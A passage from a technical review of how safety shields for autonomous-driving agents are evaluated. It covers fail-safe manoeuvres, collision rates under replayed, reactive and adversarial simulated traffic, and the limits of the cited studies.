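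Experimenters sometimes deal with the same problem at the start of an episode. The inD junction study discarded scenarios whose starting state the shield could not verify as safe, but it did not exclude any because of their final state. Ignoring the final state probably favours the unshielded agents in such comparisons. A shield with a complete proof keeps the car out of hopeless states as long as its assumptions hold, whereas an unshielded agent may end any episode in one.

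Guo and colleagues built a method to teach their driver from past mistakes, and it could also find these cases. They copy a saved traffic situation and try each available action under four conditions, one with the traffic unchanged and three with the other cars' motion altered. After the action, one of two simple driving policies takes over, for a total of four seconds. An action counts as recoverable if, under every condition, at least one policy avoids a collision. When a run ends in a crash, they step back through the saved situations to the latest one that had a recoverable action.

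An experimenter could apply this check to the last frame of every collision-free episode. It would catch the car in the example, but it might also flag a car that a better driver could save, because it tries only two simple policies. The check also has a cut-off, so it would pass a car that would crash after five seconds. With log replay, the experimenter would have to invent what the other cars do after the recording ends.

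### Covering an unlimited drive with a short look-ahead

A check that looks only 0.8 seconds ahead would not prevent the crash in the example. At 30 m/s the car covers 24 m in that time, so it can hold its speed and still pass the check until the queue is 24 m away. Even if the car brakes fully from there, it hits the queue at about 82 km/h.

Looking ahead for the whole drive is impractical, so the shield can instead restrict the states into which an action may lead. Call a state covered if the shield holds a verified fail-safe manoeuvre that begins there and ends in a state where the car can remain safe indefinitely, such as a standstill in a suitable place. The shield then follows two rules:

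- It accepts an action only if every state the action could lead to is covered.
- If no action passes, the car carries out the fail-safe manoeuvre it already has.

Both rules lead from one covered state to another. Under the second rule, the rest of the manoeuvre provides the cover. If $C$ is the set of covered states and $s_k$ is the state at step $k$, then

$$s_0 \in C \;\text{ and }\; (s_k \in C \Rightarrow s_{k+1} \in C) \quad\Rightarrow\quad s_k \in C \text{ for all } k.$$

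Suppose the shield decides every 0.4 seconds, during which the car travels 12 m towards the same queue. It lets the car hold its speed for another step only if the queue is at least 12 + 56.25 = 68.25 m away. At any shorter distance, the car starts the braking manoeuvre that the shield verified one step earlier, and stops in time. The shield must therefore look ahead 0.4 seconds plus the 3.75 seconds the car takes to stop. This look-ahead depends on the car's speed and brakes, and is the same whether the drive lasts ten seconds or ten hours.

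The basic shield of Kochdumper and colleagues doesn't impose this condition, so its guarantee ends after 0.8 seconds. Either extension they suggest would add the condition.

### How the fail-safe manoeuvre can fail

The chain breaks if the first state isn't covered, or if another road user exceeds the limits against which the shield checked the stored manoeuvre. Computing time is another weak point. Kochdumper and colleagues describe a standard remedy, which is to reserve a fixed time for the calculation, predict every state the car could reach by then, and plan from there. If the calculation overruns, the car keeps to its last verified plan or starts a fail-safe manoeuvre. Their plans last 0.8 seconds and the shield replaces them after 0.4, so without a separate manoeuvre an old plan can cover one missed update but not two. In the driving test the optimisation took 0.043 seconds on average,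 which leaves plenty of time to spare, but the average doesn't show how long the slowest case took.

The manoeuvre may also end somewhere unsafe. Most driving shields treat a standstill as the safe state, but a car that stops in a traffic lane relies on the driver behind to avoid hitting it. *Safety Blind Spot in Remote Driving* (2025) simulates a remotely driven car that loses its connection and immediately brakes to a standstill in front of a human driver. When that driver took 2.5 seconds to react, 86 percent of the selected scenarios ended in a rear-end collision. That figure is much higher than it would be in ordinary traffic because of how the scenarios were selected, and the study did not test a shield. Gentler braking lowered the collision rate, but the simulation covered only rear-end collisions, and a car that takes longer to stop is more likely to hit something in front.

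Even a guarantee for unlimited time may not extend to such a collision, because it covers only those that the ego vehicle causes.

### When collisions happen during a run

If collisions were equally likely throughout an episode, doubling its length would roughly double a small collision rate. The evidence on when collisions occur is limited and conflicting, and it comes from unshielded drivers.

Guo and colleagues report how many runs succeeded and how many steps the average run lasted, which is enough to work out how soon the failed runs ended. In their densest traffic, 83.3 percent of runs lasted all 30 steps, and the average over all runs was 25.77. The failed runs therefore lasted

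$$\frac{25.77 - 0.833 \times 30}{0.167} \approx 4.6 \text{ steps}$$

on average. For the four language-model drivers they compared, in three traffic settings, the same calculation gives averages of 2 to 9 steps. With a constant risk, the average would be about 13 to 15.

Highway-env's traffic setup may explain this. The other cars start ahead of the ego vehicle, which begins at 25 m/s in Farama's code, on a road with a 30 m/s limit. An ego vehicle that avoids a crash in the first few seconds by slowing to 11 m/s probably falls behind the other cars and has a fairly empty road for the rest of the run. If so, most of the 30-second run tests very little, and extending it to 60 seconds would reveal few additional crashes.

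The risk does not fade in this way on longer and busier routes. In *Driving on Memory*, Löwens, Funke and Condurache (2026) tested a planner that could not see other cars. It received no camera images of the current scene, only its own speed and acceleration, a navigation command and stored impressions from earlier drives at the same place. It scored 91.1 out of 100 on NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores four-second plans, compared with 93.7 for the same planner with cameras. Löwens and colleagues explain that over four seconds, the starting speed and acceleration partly reveal what the recorded driver was about to do. For example, a car already braking for a red light can keep braking.

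On Bench2Drive, a set of 220 longer closed-loop routes, the planner without cameras completed 21 without an infraction, and the version with cameras completed about 67. Löwens and colleagues also plotted the share of routes still collision-free against distance driven, and the gap between the two versions generally widened with distance.

The benchmarks differed in more than episode length. On a third, HUGSIM, episodes lasted up to 56 seconds, yet the planner scored 32.2 without cameras and 36.4 with them. The routes there are mostly straight and demand little interaction. On a fourth, RealEngine, the horizon was equally short in both tests, but the two versions scored about the same when they planned once, and 72.3 and 88.2 when they had to keep replanning from wherever their own driving had taken them.

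Test length can change which of two methods looks safer. In *Goal-Oriented Reactive Simulation for Closed-Loop Trajectory Prediction*, Yadav and Meisen (2026) trained one driving model among simulated cars that reacted to it and another among replayed cars, then tested both in six-second log replays. The model trained with reactive cars had over 23 percent fewer collisions in the first second, but the other model did better in the last two seconds.

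Test length also has a practical limit, because the simulated traffic may deteriorate in longer runs. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) found that in extended runs, the collision rate was 0.25 for one learned traffic model and 0.005 for SUMO. A second learned model had a collision rate below 0.004, but its cars left the road more often than SUMO's.

### From episodes to hours and kilometres

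Collision rates per episode are hard to compare when episodes differ in length, so it helps to convert them to rates per hour or kilometer driven. If the 2,000 scenarios of Kochdumper and colleagues lasted ten seconds each, the shielded car drove for 5.6 hours. With zero collisions in that time, the rule of three gives a rate of at most one collision per 1.9 hours, with 95 percent confidence. At an assumed speed of 20 m/s, the car drove 400 km, and the limit is one collision per 133 km.

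*Scaling Is All You Need* (Harmel, Paras and colleagues, 2023) provides a larger comparison for an unshielded agent. The agent collided in 0.46 percent of 10,000 replayed ten-second segments of San Francisco traffic.

| Test | Driving time | Collisions | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kochdumper and colleagues, no shield | 5.6 h (assumed) | 10 | One per 33 minutes |
| Kochdumper and colleagues, with shield | 5.6 h (assumed) | 0 | At most one per 1.9 hours |
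| Harmel and colleagues, no shield | 27.8 h | 46 | One per 36 minutes |
| Guo and colleagues, four lanes, no shield | 42 min | 6 | One per 7 minutes |
| Guo and colleagues, densest traffic, no shield | 39 min | 15 | One per 2.6 minutes |

Harmel and colleagues' collision rate of half a percent amounts to a crash every half hour. The figure is biased in both directions. Replayed cars cannot avoid the agent, which adds crashes, but the team chose the version of the agent that did best on these same segments, which lowers the rate.

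Human drivers crash far less often. The US figures that Kalra and Paddock used imply about one reported crash per 530,000 miles (850,000 km), or one per 12,000 hours at 20 m/s. The human benchmark for Los Angeles in Waymo's 2026 comparison works out to one crash with a serious injury or death per 6.6 million miles.

These rates measure different things. Drivers don't report every scraped bumper, but a simulator records any contact. Harmel and colleagues draw a box around each vehicle that includes its mirrors and sensors, so overlapping boxes count as a collision even if the vehicles themselves would have narrowly missed each other. Shield studies often leave out crashes that others cause, while the human figures include them. Human drivers also cover long stretches of empty road, while test scenarios usually put other cars nearby.

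Even a generous adjustment for these differences would not account for the gap between 133 km and 850,000 km. The shielded car's actual collision rate may be far below the bound, but the car would have to complete about 13 million ten-second episodes without a collision to bring the bound down to the human rate of reported crashes.

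## Repeating the test with traffic that reacts

Collision rates per hour still depend on how the other cars behave. Several teams have tried to make recorded scenes responsive by letting the other cars react once the ego vehicle departs from what the original driver did. If they run the same scenes with and without these reactions, the difference shows how much of a collision count came from the traffic model. Nearly all of these comparisons used unshielded planners, so they provide only indirect evidence about shields.

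### Turning a recording into reactive traffic

The simplest method keeps only the vehicles' starting positions from the recording. *Towards learning-based planning* describes nuPlan's reactive mode, in which each vehicle then follows the centre line of its lane at a speed set by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Pedestrians and cyclists still follow their recorded paths, because the nuPlan team considered their behaviour "often uncooperative and thus hard to model". A pedestrian can therefore walk into the side of a car that has stopped on the crossing.

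The testbed in *AETHER* keeps more of the recording. Each vehicle follows its recorded path at its recorded speed until the ego vehicle or another car blocks the way within 60 m. The IDM then slows it down. Once the way is clear, the vehicle drives up to 3 m/s faster than its recorded speed until it is back on schedule. Two recorded cars that are both on schedule ignore each other, because real drivers kept smaller gaps than the IDM allows. The testbed also adds up to six IDM cars where traffic near the ego vehicle thins out. No car changes lanes in response to the ego vehicle, and in the main comparison the recorded pedestrians don't react to it either.

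Other teams replace the formula with a neural network trained on recordings. *nuPlan-R* (Peng, Yao and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model, which refines random noise step by step into plausible paths. Ten times a second, the model updates the traffic based on the current positions of all vehicles, including the ego vehicle. To save computing time, the team applies the model only to the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, which they pick by distance, relative speed and heading. The other vehicles follow the recording.

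*Apollo World* (2026), from a team at Baidu, uses one learned model for all the surrounding road users. The model builds each movement from short motion segments, with a set of 2,048 for each type of road user. Every simulated driver has a destination but no arrival time, so it can wait or give way. Before a car moves, the software checks the chosen motion for collisions, and a conventional planner takes over if the check fails. This gives each simulated car something like a shield. The team switched this fallback off to measure the model by itself. Anyone who tests a shielded ego vehicle in such traffic should report whether the fallback was on, because if it was, the other cars may have prevented crashes that the ego vehicle's shield did not.

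### The same drives under replay and reactive traffic

*AETHER* makes the most direct comparison. It tested four unshielded end-to-end planners, which turn sensor data directly into a planned path, on 55 held-out scenes from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. Each planner drove every scene three times in each mode, once from the recorded starting state and twice from a slightly shifted one. Episodes lasted up to 12 seconds. Four replay runs failed for technical reasons, which left 656 pairs of episodes.

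The team blamed the ego vehicle for a collision unless it was stationary or a faster vehicle hit it from behind. The table shows how many episodes had each kind of collision.

| Planner | At fault, replay | At fault, reactive | Not at fault, replay | Not at fault, reactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFuser | 28 | 32 | 50 | 1 |
| UniAD | 26 | 29 | 52 | 0 |
| GaussianFusion | 24 | 32 | 58 | 8 |
| VAD | 35 | 46 | 35 | 0 |
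| All four | 113 | 139 | 195 | 9 |

When the other traffic could react, collisions not blamed on the planner fell from 30 percent of episodes to about 1 percent. Nearly all such crashes with these planners therefore depended on the vehicles behind being unable to brake, which is good evidence for excluding these crashes from a log-replay result.

At-fault collisions rose by 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2 to +10. The team computed the interval by resampling whole scenes to account for clustering, which makes 2,000 scenarios less informative than 2,000 independent trials. The interval is wide because the test used only 55 scenes. It includes zero, so the team reports no significant change in the main text. Yet in the abstract they state that replay is "under-counting collisions caused by the ego itself", which is a stronger claim than the test supports. The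 count rose for all four planners, but they drove the same 55 scenes, so the four results are not independent.

Longer episodes are another reason to expect some increase in at-fault collisions in reactive traffic. According to the written protocol, any vehicle collision ends the episode (though a sample settings file stops only for at-fault ones). If a replayed car hits the ego vehicle halfway through, the planner has no chance to cause a crash in the second half. In one scene the team illustrates, the follower hits the ego vehicle after 5.75 seconds under replay, but in reactive traffic it brakes and the episode runs its full 12 seconds. The planner could therefore cause more crashes per episode in reactive traffic without driving any worse, so at-fault collisions per hour driven would be a fairer comparison.

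The simulator, rather than the planner, may have caused some of the at-fault crashes. The testbed reconstructs camera images from the recording, and the images get worse as the ego vehicle strays from the recorded route. In reactive traffic, only 64 percent of the at-fault collisions happened where the team considered the images trustworthy. Poor images may have contributed to the other 50 or so. Tests that give the agent the exact positions of the other cars, as the inD junction study did, avoid this problem.

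The team also tried much cruder reactive traffic on 20 of the scenes, replacing the recorded vehicles with three IDM cars. This changed whether a collision occurred in 52 percent of UniAD's episodes and 45 percent of TransFuser's, compared with 5 to 6 percent when they repeated the original test. The team cautions that the swap changed the density of the traffic as well as its behaviour, so the result bounds the effect of the traffic model but doesn't isolate it. Still, experimenters make roughly the same change when they test an agent among a few scripted cars instead of on a recorded street, and here it raised UniAD's driving score from 0.44 to 0.59 on a scale of 0 to 1.

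### Reacting by formula and reacting by imitation

On nuPlan, researchers routinely test planners both with traffic that reacts and with traffic that doesn't. In each mode, the planner gets a score that combines safety, progress, comfort and compliance with traffic rules. Both modes use 15-second episodes (*Plan-R1*, 2025), so a difference between the two scores doesn't come from the time limit.

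The score penalises only at-fault collisions, so eliminating rear-end crashes does little to raise it. In the nuPlan team's tests, a planner based on the IDM scored 0.73 under replay and 0.76 in reactive traffic, while a learned planner scored 0.68 under replay and 0.67 in reactive traffic. The team warns that the IDM planner may have an unfair advantage in reactive mode, where the other cars follow a similar formula.

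Scores for other learned planners drop more. *CaRL* (2025) reports that Diffusion Planner, which learned by imitating human drivers, scored 90 out of 100 under replay and 83 among IDM cars. The paper attributes the drop to the trouble such planners have adapting to IDM traffic after training on recordings. A planner trained by reinforcement learning scored 91.3 under replay and 90.6 among IDM cars.

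A planner may do worse in reactive traffic because it has a real weakness or because the simulated traffic is unrealistic. Peng and colleagues checked this by running the recorded human drive through the same test. On a random set of scenes, it scored 75.86 among IDM cars and 94.25 among cars controlled by their learned model. The human driver had got through these scenes in real traffic, but the IDM cars did not behave like the cars the driver had met. This test reverses log replay, since the ego vehicle is now the recording and cannot respond to the other cars.

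On a set of harder scenes, the planner with hand-written rules beat both learned planners below in IDM traffic and lost to both in learned traffic:

| Driver of the ego vehicle | Score in IDM traffic | Score in learned traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded human | 68.80 | 85.85 |
| PDM-Closed (hand-written rules) | 75.19 | 67.33 |
| Diffusion Planner (learned) | 68.83 | 75.70 |
| PlanTF (learned) | 60.34 | 73.41 |

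Peng and colleagues conclude that their traffic allows a fairer test. The human scores partly support them, since a benchmark on which ordinary human driving loses 30 points is flawed. But their traffic model learned to continue scenes as the recordings do, and some cars around the ego vehicle still replay recordings. The traffic will therefore fit around an ego vehicle that stays close to the human's path. Planners that imitate humans may benefit from this, just as the IDM planner benefits from IDM traffic.

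Reactive traffic doesn't always change the collision rate in the same direction either. With Diffusion Planner driving in eight-second simulations, Peng and colleagues measured an ego collision rate of 1.53 percent under replay, 2.33 percent with IDM cars and 1.45 percent with cars driven by a learned model. IDM traffic added collisions here but removed them in the *AETHER* test, probably because nuPlan's IDM cars leave their recorded paths for the lane centre and respond only to what is ahead of them, whereas the AETHER cars stay on the paths that real drivers took. Peng and colleagues show a junction where one IDM car follows its centre line and cuts into the ego vehicle's path, and another does not give way.

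### Good imitation and poor reactions

Drivers' reactions are hard to check because recordings show only what other drivers did after the ego vehicle's actual manoeuvre, not what they would have done after a different one. *AETHER* states that nobody has tested whether its reactive traffic matches real driving. Peng and colleagues found that the distribution of times to collision (how soon two cars would meet if they carried on as they were) was much closer to the recordings in their traffic than in IDM traffic, where drivers were too cautious. This comparison is a useful check on ordinary traffic, but it can't establish how the driver behind would respond if a shield suddenly stopped the car.

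*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) specifically tests how traffic models react. It takes 2,636 scenes from nuPlan and gives the ego vehicle a new path that conflicts with the recorded traffic. The ego vehicle takes the same route at a different speed in 937 scenes, shifts sideways in 900, for example to change lanes, and goes in another direction in 799. A planner proposed the paths, rules removed unsuitable ones, and people checked that the other drivers could reasonably avoid a crash in the rest. The ego vehicle follows its path for eight seconds whatever happens, so only the vehicles controlled by the traffic model can react to avoid a crash.

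With replayed traffic, the ego vehicle collided in 83 percent of the scenes. The team then tested six learned traffic models and counted how many cars per scene were at fault for hitting the ego vehicle. For comparison, they ran the usual realism test, in which the model drives every car, including the ego vehicle, and is meant to reproduce the recording.

| Traffic model | Average distance from the recording | Cars hitting the ego vehicle, model drives all cars | Cars hitting the ego vehicle, ego on a new path |
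|---|---|---|---|
| MTR | 2.55 m | 0.078 | 0.146 |
| CTG | 1.94 m | 0.253 | 0.620 |
| VBD | 1.16 m | 0.082 | 0.228 |
| TrajTok | 0.83 m | 0.010 | 0.141 |
| SMART | 0.80 m | 0.013 | 0.142 |
| CATK | 0.80 m | 0.010 | 0.143 |

All six models did far better than replay, which had 0.98 such cars per scene. But how closely a model imitated the recordings was a poor guide to how well it reacted. MTR imitated them worst of the six but reacted almost as well as the best three. VBD deviated from the recordings less than half as much as MTR, but its cars hit the ego vehicle more than 1.5 times as often. Zhang and colleagues also point out that CATK imitates better than SMART and reacts slightly worse, but the difference in reaction is about two cars in 2,636 scenes and could easily be chance.

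For the three best imitators, the last column is 11 to 15 times the one before it. Part of that increase occurs because the model no longer drives the ego vehicle, and a model that drives every car can coordinate them. The rest comes from the new paths, which the team chose because they cause trouble. The increase would presumably be smaller in ordinary driving. Even so, a rate of 0.14 cars per scene would add about 370 collisions to a test of this size, and none would be the ego vehicle's fault. Experimenters who switch from replay to learned traffic will still need a rule for assigning blame.

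The results also depend on how often the traffic model updates its plans. Those above are for two updates per second. Models that updated less than once a second generally reacted worse, because they took the ego vehicle's manoeuvre into account later.

*Apollo World* trains its traffic model directly for reactions. The model first learned to imitate recordings and was then trained by reinforcement learning with heavy penalties for collisions. The second stage cut the model's collision rate with the ego vehicle from 0.32 to 0.07 percent, while its average distance from the recordings grew slightly, from 0.74 to 0.78 m. This may be a good trade, but it carries a risk for safety measurement, because simulated drivers that have learned above all not to hit anything may get out of the ego vehicle's way more reliably than people do.

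### Traffic that gives way and traffic that presses

Baidu's team also ran its robotaxi software in this traffic, which tested a complete driving system rather than a shield. Of the ordinary scenes, 92.32 percent ended without a collision under replay and 98.94 percent with reactive cars. Reactive traffic removed 86.54 percent of the replay collisions, which accounts for almost the entire change, so it can have created hardly any new ones. In a second set of scenes, all of which ended in a collision under replay, 93.68 percent ended without one when the other cars reacted. The team doesn't divide these collisions by fault, so some of the avoided ones may be robotaxi mistakes that another car compensated for.

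How much the other drivers make up for depends on their temperament, which the team can adjust. In a separate offline evaluation on scenes with dense interactions, they changed how the model picks its next motion, favouring cautious or assertive moves:

| Behaviour of the other drivers | Ego collision rate |
|---|---|
| Most conservative | 2.1% |
| Default | 3.8% |
| Most aggressive | 15.6% |

The highest rate is more than seven times the lowest, yet a paper could fairly call the traffic in all three cases "learned reactive traffic". None of the settings is the correct one, and to choose between them, an experimenter would need to know how often real drivers yield at that kind of junction in that city. Without that information, it is better to report results for the whole range than for the default alone.

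### What should carry over to a shielded agent

A non-exhaustive literature search in December 2026 found no study that tests a shielded driving agent on the same scenes under both replay and reactive traffic, although the tools to do so are available. CommonRoad is the source of the 2,000 scenarios in which Kochdumper and colleagues' agent had no collisions. *Automatic Traffic Scenario Conversion from OpenSCENARIO to CommonRoad* (2023) explains that CommonRoad offers interactive scenarios as well as recordings. In the interactive ones, a traffic simulator such as SUMO makes the other cars respond to the ego vehicle.

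The nearest result is from *PC-Diffuser* (Ku and Lyu, 2026), which added a safety filter to a diffusion-based planner and tested it in nuPlan's reactive IDM traffic. When the ego vehicle would come too close to another vehicle's predicted path, the filter changes the planned speed but not the steering. The test used 68 scenes in which the planner had crashed without the filter. With the filter, it crashed in seven of them (10.29 percent). This test could not show whether the filter causes crashes in scenes where the planner had not crashed before. However, the planner's overall driving score also improved on two standard sets of scenes.

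The seven crashes do not contradict the stronger proofs behind set-based shields, because Ku and Lyu use predicted paths, not every position the other vehicle could reach. Their proof that a safe speed always exists relies on the car being able to choose a speed of zero, and its formula leaves out the other vehicle's motion. A real car cannot stop instantly, and another car can still hit it after it stops.

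If a set-based shield has a complete proof, its result of zero at-fault collisions should largely hold when the traffic reacts. The proof covers any motion within its assumed limits, whether a recording, a formula or a neural network moves the other cars. But learned traffic can break those limits, because it sometimes moves in physically impossible ways. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues, about 10 percent of the accelerations that SMART and CATK produced failed the team's feasibility check, compared with 0.16 percent in the recordings. A shielded car could therefore crash because a simulated car accelerated in a way no real car can. Experimenters should log every broken assumption so that readers can tell such a crash from a real failure.

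The zero-collision result reported by Kochdumper and colleagues is less certain to hold with reactive traffic. Their proof covers only 0.8 seconds at a time, so the result depends on the situations the shield encountered. If the other cars followed recordings, as the scenario labels suggest, the gap that the original driver used stayed open. A reactive car might close that gap, particularly if it speeds up to get back on schedule. It might also brake and widen the gap, so reactive traffic could make collisions more or less likely.

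IDM traffic may remove real rear-end crashes along with the false ones. Suppose the ego vehicle and a follower travel at 20 m/s, 26.5 m apart, and a fail-safe manoeuvre stops the ego vehicle at 8 m/s². With the AETHER settings for the IDM and a desired speed of 20 m/s, the follower starts to slow within a quarter of a second, brakes at no more than about 6 m/s² and stops in time. A human driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² hits the ego vehicle at about 43 km/h. The unshielded planners in the AETHER test had seldom braked hard before a follower hit them, so it was reasonable to treat the crashes that disappeared as false. Before drawing the same conclusion about a shield whose fallback is an emergency stop, the experimenter would have to give the simulated drivers human reaction times.

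The goal-reaching rate is harder to predict. Shielded cars keep larger gaps than people do, and real drivers move into large gaps, so the shield would make the car drop back each time. IDM cars that never change lanes can't reproduce this, but the learned cars in nuPlan-R do cut in. At junctions, drivers who give way may not help the agents that completed under a third of their drives on inD. Their shield blocks the crossing for as long as another car could enter it, and a car that has stopped to give way could still set off.

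A useful experiment would run every scene four times, with and without the shield under each kind of traffic. It would count both kinds of collision, fail-safe manoeuvres and completed drives. To find out how people respond to those manoeuvres, researchers could let them drive the car behind. *CommonRoad-Game* (2026) provides a simulator in which people control the other cars with a keyboard or steering wheel while a CommonRoad planner drives the ego vehicle. It also records their driving and exports it as new test scenarios. People in a simulator may drive less carefully because they risk nothing in a crash, but they can respond to what the shield does, which recorded drivers cannot.

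## Traffic that tries to cause a crash

Most reactive traffic imitates drivers who try to avoid crashes. In adversarial testing, researchers replace at least one of those drivers with an attacker, a simulated vehicle trained or optimised to make the ego vehicle crash. An attacker can expose in hours a weakness that might take years to show up by chance. But a crash may only mean that the attacker did something no driver could have avoided, so researchers need a rule for which crashes count. Most of these tests involve agents that have no shield, or whose shield is switched off.

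### How the attacker learns

Kuutti, Fallah and Bowden (2020), in *Training Adversarial Agents to Exploit Weaknesses in Deep Control Policies*, trained a lead car to make the ego vehicle run into it from behind. The two cars drive along a straight highway, and the ego vehicle aims to stay two seconds behind. This time headway, $t_h$, is the gap divided by the ego vehicle's speed. The attacker learns by reinforcement learning:

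1. Every 0.04 seconds, it observes the ego vehicle's speed and acceleration, the difference in speed and the headway.
2. It chooses its own acceleration, from braking at 6 m/s² to speeding up at 2 m/s².
3. The ego vehicle responds with its own policy, which stays fixed throughout the test.
4. The attacker receives a reward of $\min(1/t_h,\,100)$.
5. The episode ends at a collision or after five minutes. Over 2,500 episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the attacker's policy to earn more reward.

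The attacker's reward is 0.5 per step at the intended headway of two seconds, 2 at half a second, and 100 at contact. The attacker learns only from how the ego vehicle responds, so it needs no access to that vehicle's neural network.

### Why the attacker needs limits

An attacker with no limits on how it drives can hit any car. Suppose it is driving alongside the ego vehicle, 1.7 m away, and the ego vehicle has a barrier on its other side. The attacker swerves with a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s² and makes contact after 0.8 seconds. Even if the ego vehicle brakes at 8 m/s² from the moment the swerve begins, it drops back only 2.7 m in that time, less than the full car length it needs to get clear. The crash would happen with any policy in the ego vehicle, so it can't be used to judge the policy under test.

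Capito, Weng and colleagues (2020) make this point more generally in *A Modeled Approach for Online Adversarial Test of Operational Vehicle Safety*. An attacker that knows where the ego vehicle will go and has enough control over its own motion is guaranteed to catch the ego vehicle eventually. Even without that knowledge, the attacker can force a collision once it is close enough. They therefore kept their attacker between 5 and 45 m/s, assumed weak acceleration and braking, and did not let it hit the ego vehicle from behind in the same lane. Under these limits, the ego vehicle typically avoided a collision if it drove conservatively or took extreme evasive action. In one run, it escaped by accelerating at 2.6 m/s², well above the 0.67 m/s² maximum assumed in the attacker's plan. The attacker's guarantee, like a shield's, holds only while the other car stays within the assumed limits.

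Not every study sets such limits. *AuthSim* (2025) criticises attackers whose reward encourages any form of attack, because the resulting scenarios often violate physical limits and leave the ego vehicle no way to escape. Kuutti and colleagues similarly criticise an earlier study by Behzadan and Munir, in which the attacker approached from behind at high speed.

Their own limits leave a careful follower enough room. In the harshest case, the lead car brakes from 35 to 12 m/s at 6 m/s², on a road so slippery that the ego vehicle manages only 3.9 m/s². (The lead car could not brake that hard on such a road either, so this overstates the danger.) If the ego vehicle takes a full second to react, the gap shrinks by

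$$23 \times 1 + \frac{23^2}{2}\left(\frac{1}{3.9}-\frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 47 \text{ m}.$$

At 35 m/s, a two-second headway is 70 m. A car that keeps its intended headway and speed can therefore avoid a crash even when the attacker brakes as hard as the test allows, so a collision suggests a fault in the car's policy.

### Ten hours without a collision, then 11,227

Kuutti and colleagues attacked two unshielded car-following policies. One had learned by imitating another driver and the other by reinforcement learning. Each had already driven for ten hours without a collision behind a scripted lead car, including emergency manoeuvres.

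The team trained five attackers for each policy and speed range, for a total of 100,000 episodes and more than 8,000 simulated hours. The table shows the number of collisions in each set of 12,500 episodes, calculated from the published averages.

| Lead car's speed range | Imitation policy | Reinforcement learning policy |
|---|---|---|
| 17–30 m/s (the training range) | 2,433 | 0 |
| 12–30 m/s | 3,998 | 0 |
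| 17–35 m/s | 1,576 | 6 |
| 12–35 m/s | 3,220 | 10 |
| Total | 11,227 | 16 |

In traffic designed to cause crashes, the imitation policy crashed about 700 times as often as the other policy, although it had looked safer in the ten hours of scripted testing. In that test, its headway never fell below 1.74 seconds, while the other policy's once fell to 1.11 seconds.

The ego vehicle's flaw was that it kept accelerating whenever the headway exceeded two seconds, even if it was much faster than the lead car and the lead car was already slowing down. Some attackers learned to vary their speed until the ego vehicle was accelerating hard to catch up, then brake as hard as they could. The scripted lead car had the same acceleration limits and a higher top speed, 40 m/s, but never happened to make this sequence of moves.

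The reinforcement learning policy crashed only when the lead car could go faster than 30 m/s, the top of the range in which the policy had trained. An attack that finds no crashes may just have stopped too early. With speed limits of 17 to 35 m/s, the first crash came after 2,451 of the 2,500 episodes on average, so a slightly shorter test would probably have found none there too.

These totals are not crash rates, because an attacker repeats any trick that works. Kuutti and colleagues observed that each training run tended to settle on one type of behaviour, so the 11,227 collisions may come from only a few distinct weaknesses. The ten scripted hours were weak evidence even about ordinary traffic. They amount to 120 five-minute episodes, and by the rule of three, a crash rate of up to 2.5 percent per episode is consistent with seeing no crashes in that many episodes.

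### Safety cages that were off during the test

A follow-up study seems at first to test a shield under attack. In *Weakly Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Highway Driving via Virtual Safety Cages*, Kuutti, Bowden and Fallah (2021) trained car-following agents with two "safety cages", rules that force the car to brake when it gets too close. One rule uses time headway and the other uses time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. The car applies the strongest braking command from the agent or either rule.

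| Measure | No forced braking | Partial braking | Full braking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time headway | Above 1.6 s | 20% at 1.6 s, rising to 50% at 1 s | 0.5 s or less |
| Time to collision | Above 2.5 s | 0% at 2.5 s, rising to 50% at 1.5 s | 1 s or less |

If the ego vehicle is 36 m behind the lead car and both travel at 30 m/s, its headway is 1.2 seconds. The first rule then requires 40 percent braking, while the second requires none because the gap isn't shrinking.

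These rules are a shield, but they lack the kind of proof described in the first section because they don't calculate whether the car can still stop. Under these rules alone, a car that is travelling at 30 m/s and can brake at up to 8 m/s² would start to brake 75 m from a stationary car, but too gently, and would hit it at about 50 km/h. This case doesn't arise in the study because the lead car never drives slower than 12 m/s.

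During training, an agent without the cages crashed 30 times in 5,000 episodes, while an agent with them never crashed. Kuutti and colleagues then switched the cages off for all the final tests to see what the agents had learned. They tested "deep" agents with several layers and a memory, and deliberately weakened "shallow" agents with a single layer of 50 neurons. Each agent drove 120 ordinary five-minute episodes. The team then trained three attackers against each agent in each of two speed ranges, for 2,500 episodes per attacker.

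| Agent, tested without cages | Collisions in 120 ordinary episodes | Shortest headway | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep, trained without cages | 0 | 1.53 s | Kept a safe distance |
| Deep, trained with cages | 0 | 1.69 s | Kept a slightly larger distance |
| Shallow, trained without cages | 120 | 0 s | Kept colliding |
| Shallow, trained with cages | 0 | 0.79 s | Avoided collisions, but came much closer in the slower range |

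So the zero-collision results describe the trained policies. They are evidence that training with a shield can teach an agent to drive more safely, but they don't measure how the shield performs under attack.

The results also contrast with the highD studies, where agents trained with a shield crashed in more than a fifth of tests once the researchers removed it. A likely reason is that Kuutti and colleagues deducted reward whenever the agent triggered a cage. Wang's agent also became much less dependent on its shield after training with a penalty for corrections. Following one car in one lane is also a simpler task.

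### Searching for likely crashes that are the car's fault

An attacker rewarded only for closing the gap isn't trained to behave like a plausible road user. Adaptive Stress Testing, first used on aircraft collision-avoidance systems, searches for the most likely way for a system to fail. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, applied it to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The car used the Intelligent Driver Model and had no shield.

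At each step, the search algorithm chooses the pedestrian's acceleration and the error in the car's measurements of the pedestrian's position and speed. Its reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the car and pedestrian collide} \\ -10{,}000 - 1{,}000\,D & \text{if time runs out first} \\ -M & \text{at every other step} \end{cases}$$

where $D$ is the distance between them when time runs out and $M$ measures how unusual the chosen movement and errors are. The large penalty makes the algorithm look for a collision, and the small ones make it prefer a collision that needs nothing very strange to happen.

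A car may be unable to prevent even a likely crash. In a test with two cars and two pedestrians, where coming within half a metre counted as a failure, the search returned 25 failures. In all 25, a pedestrian moved too close to a car that had already stopped.

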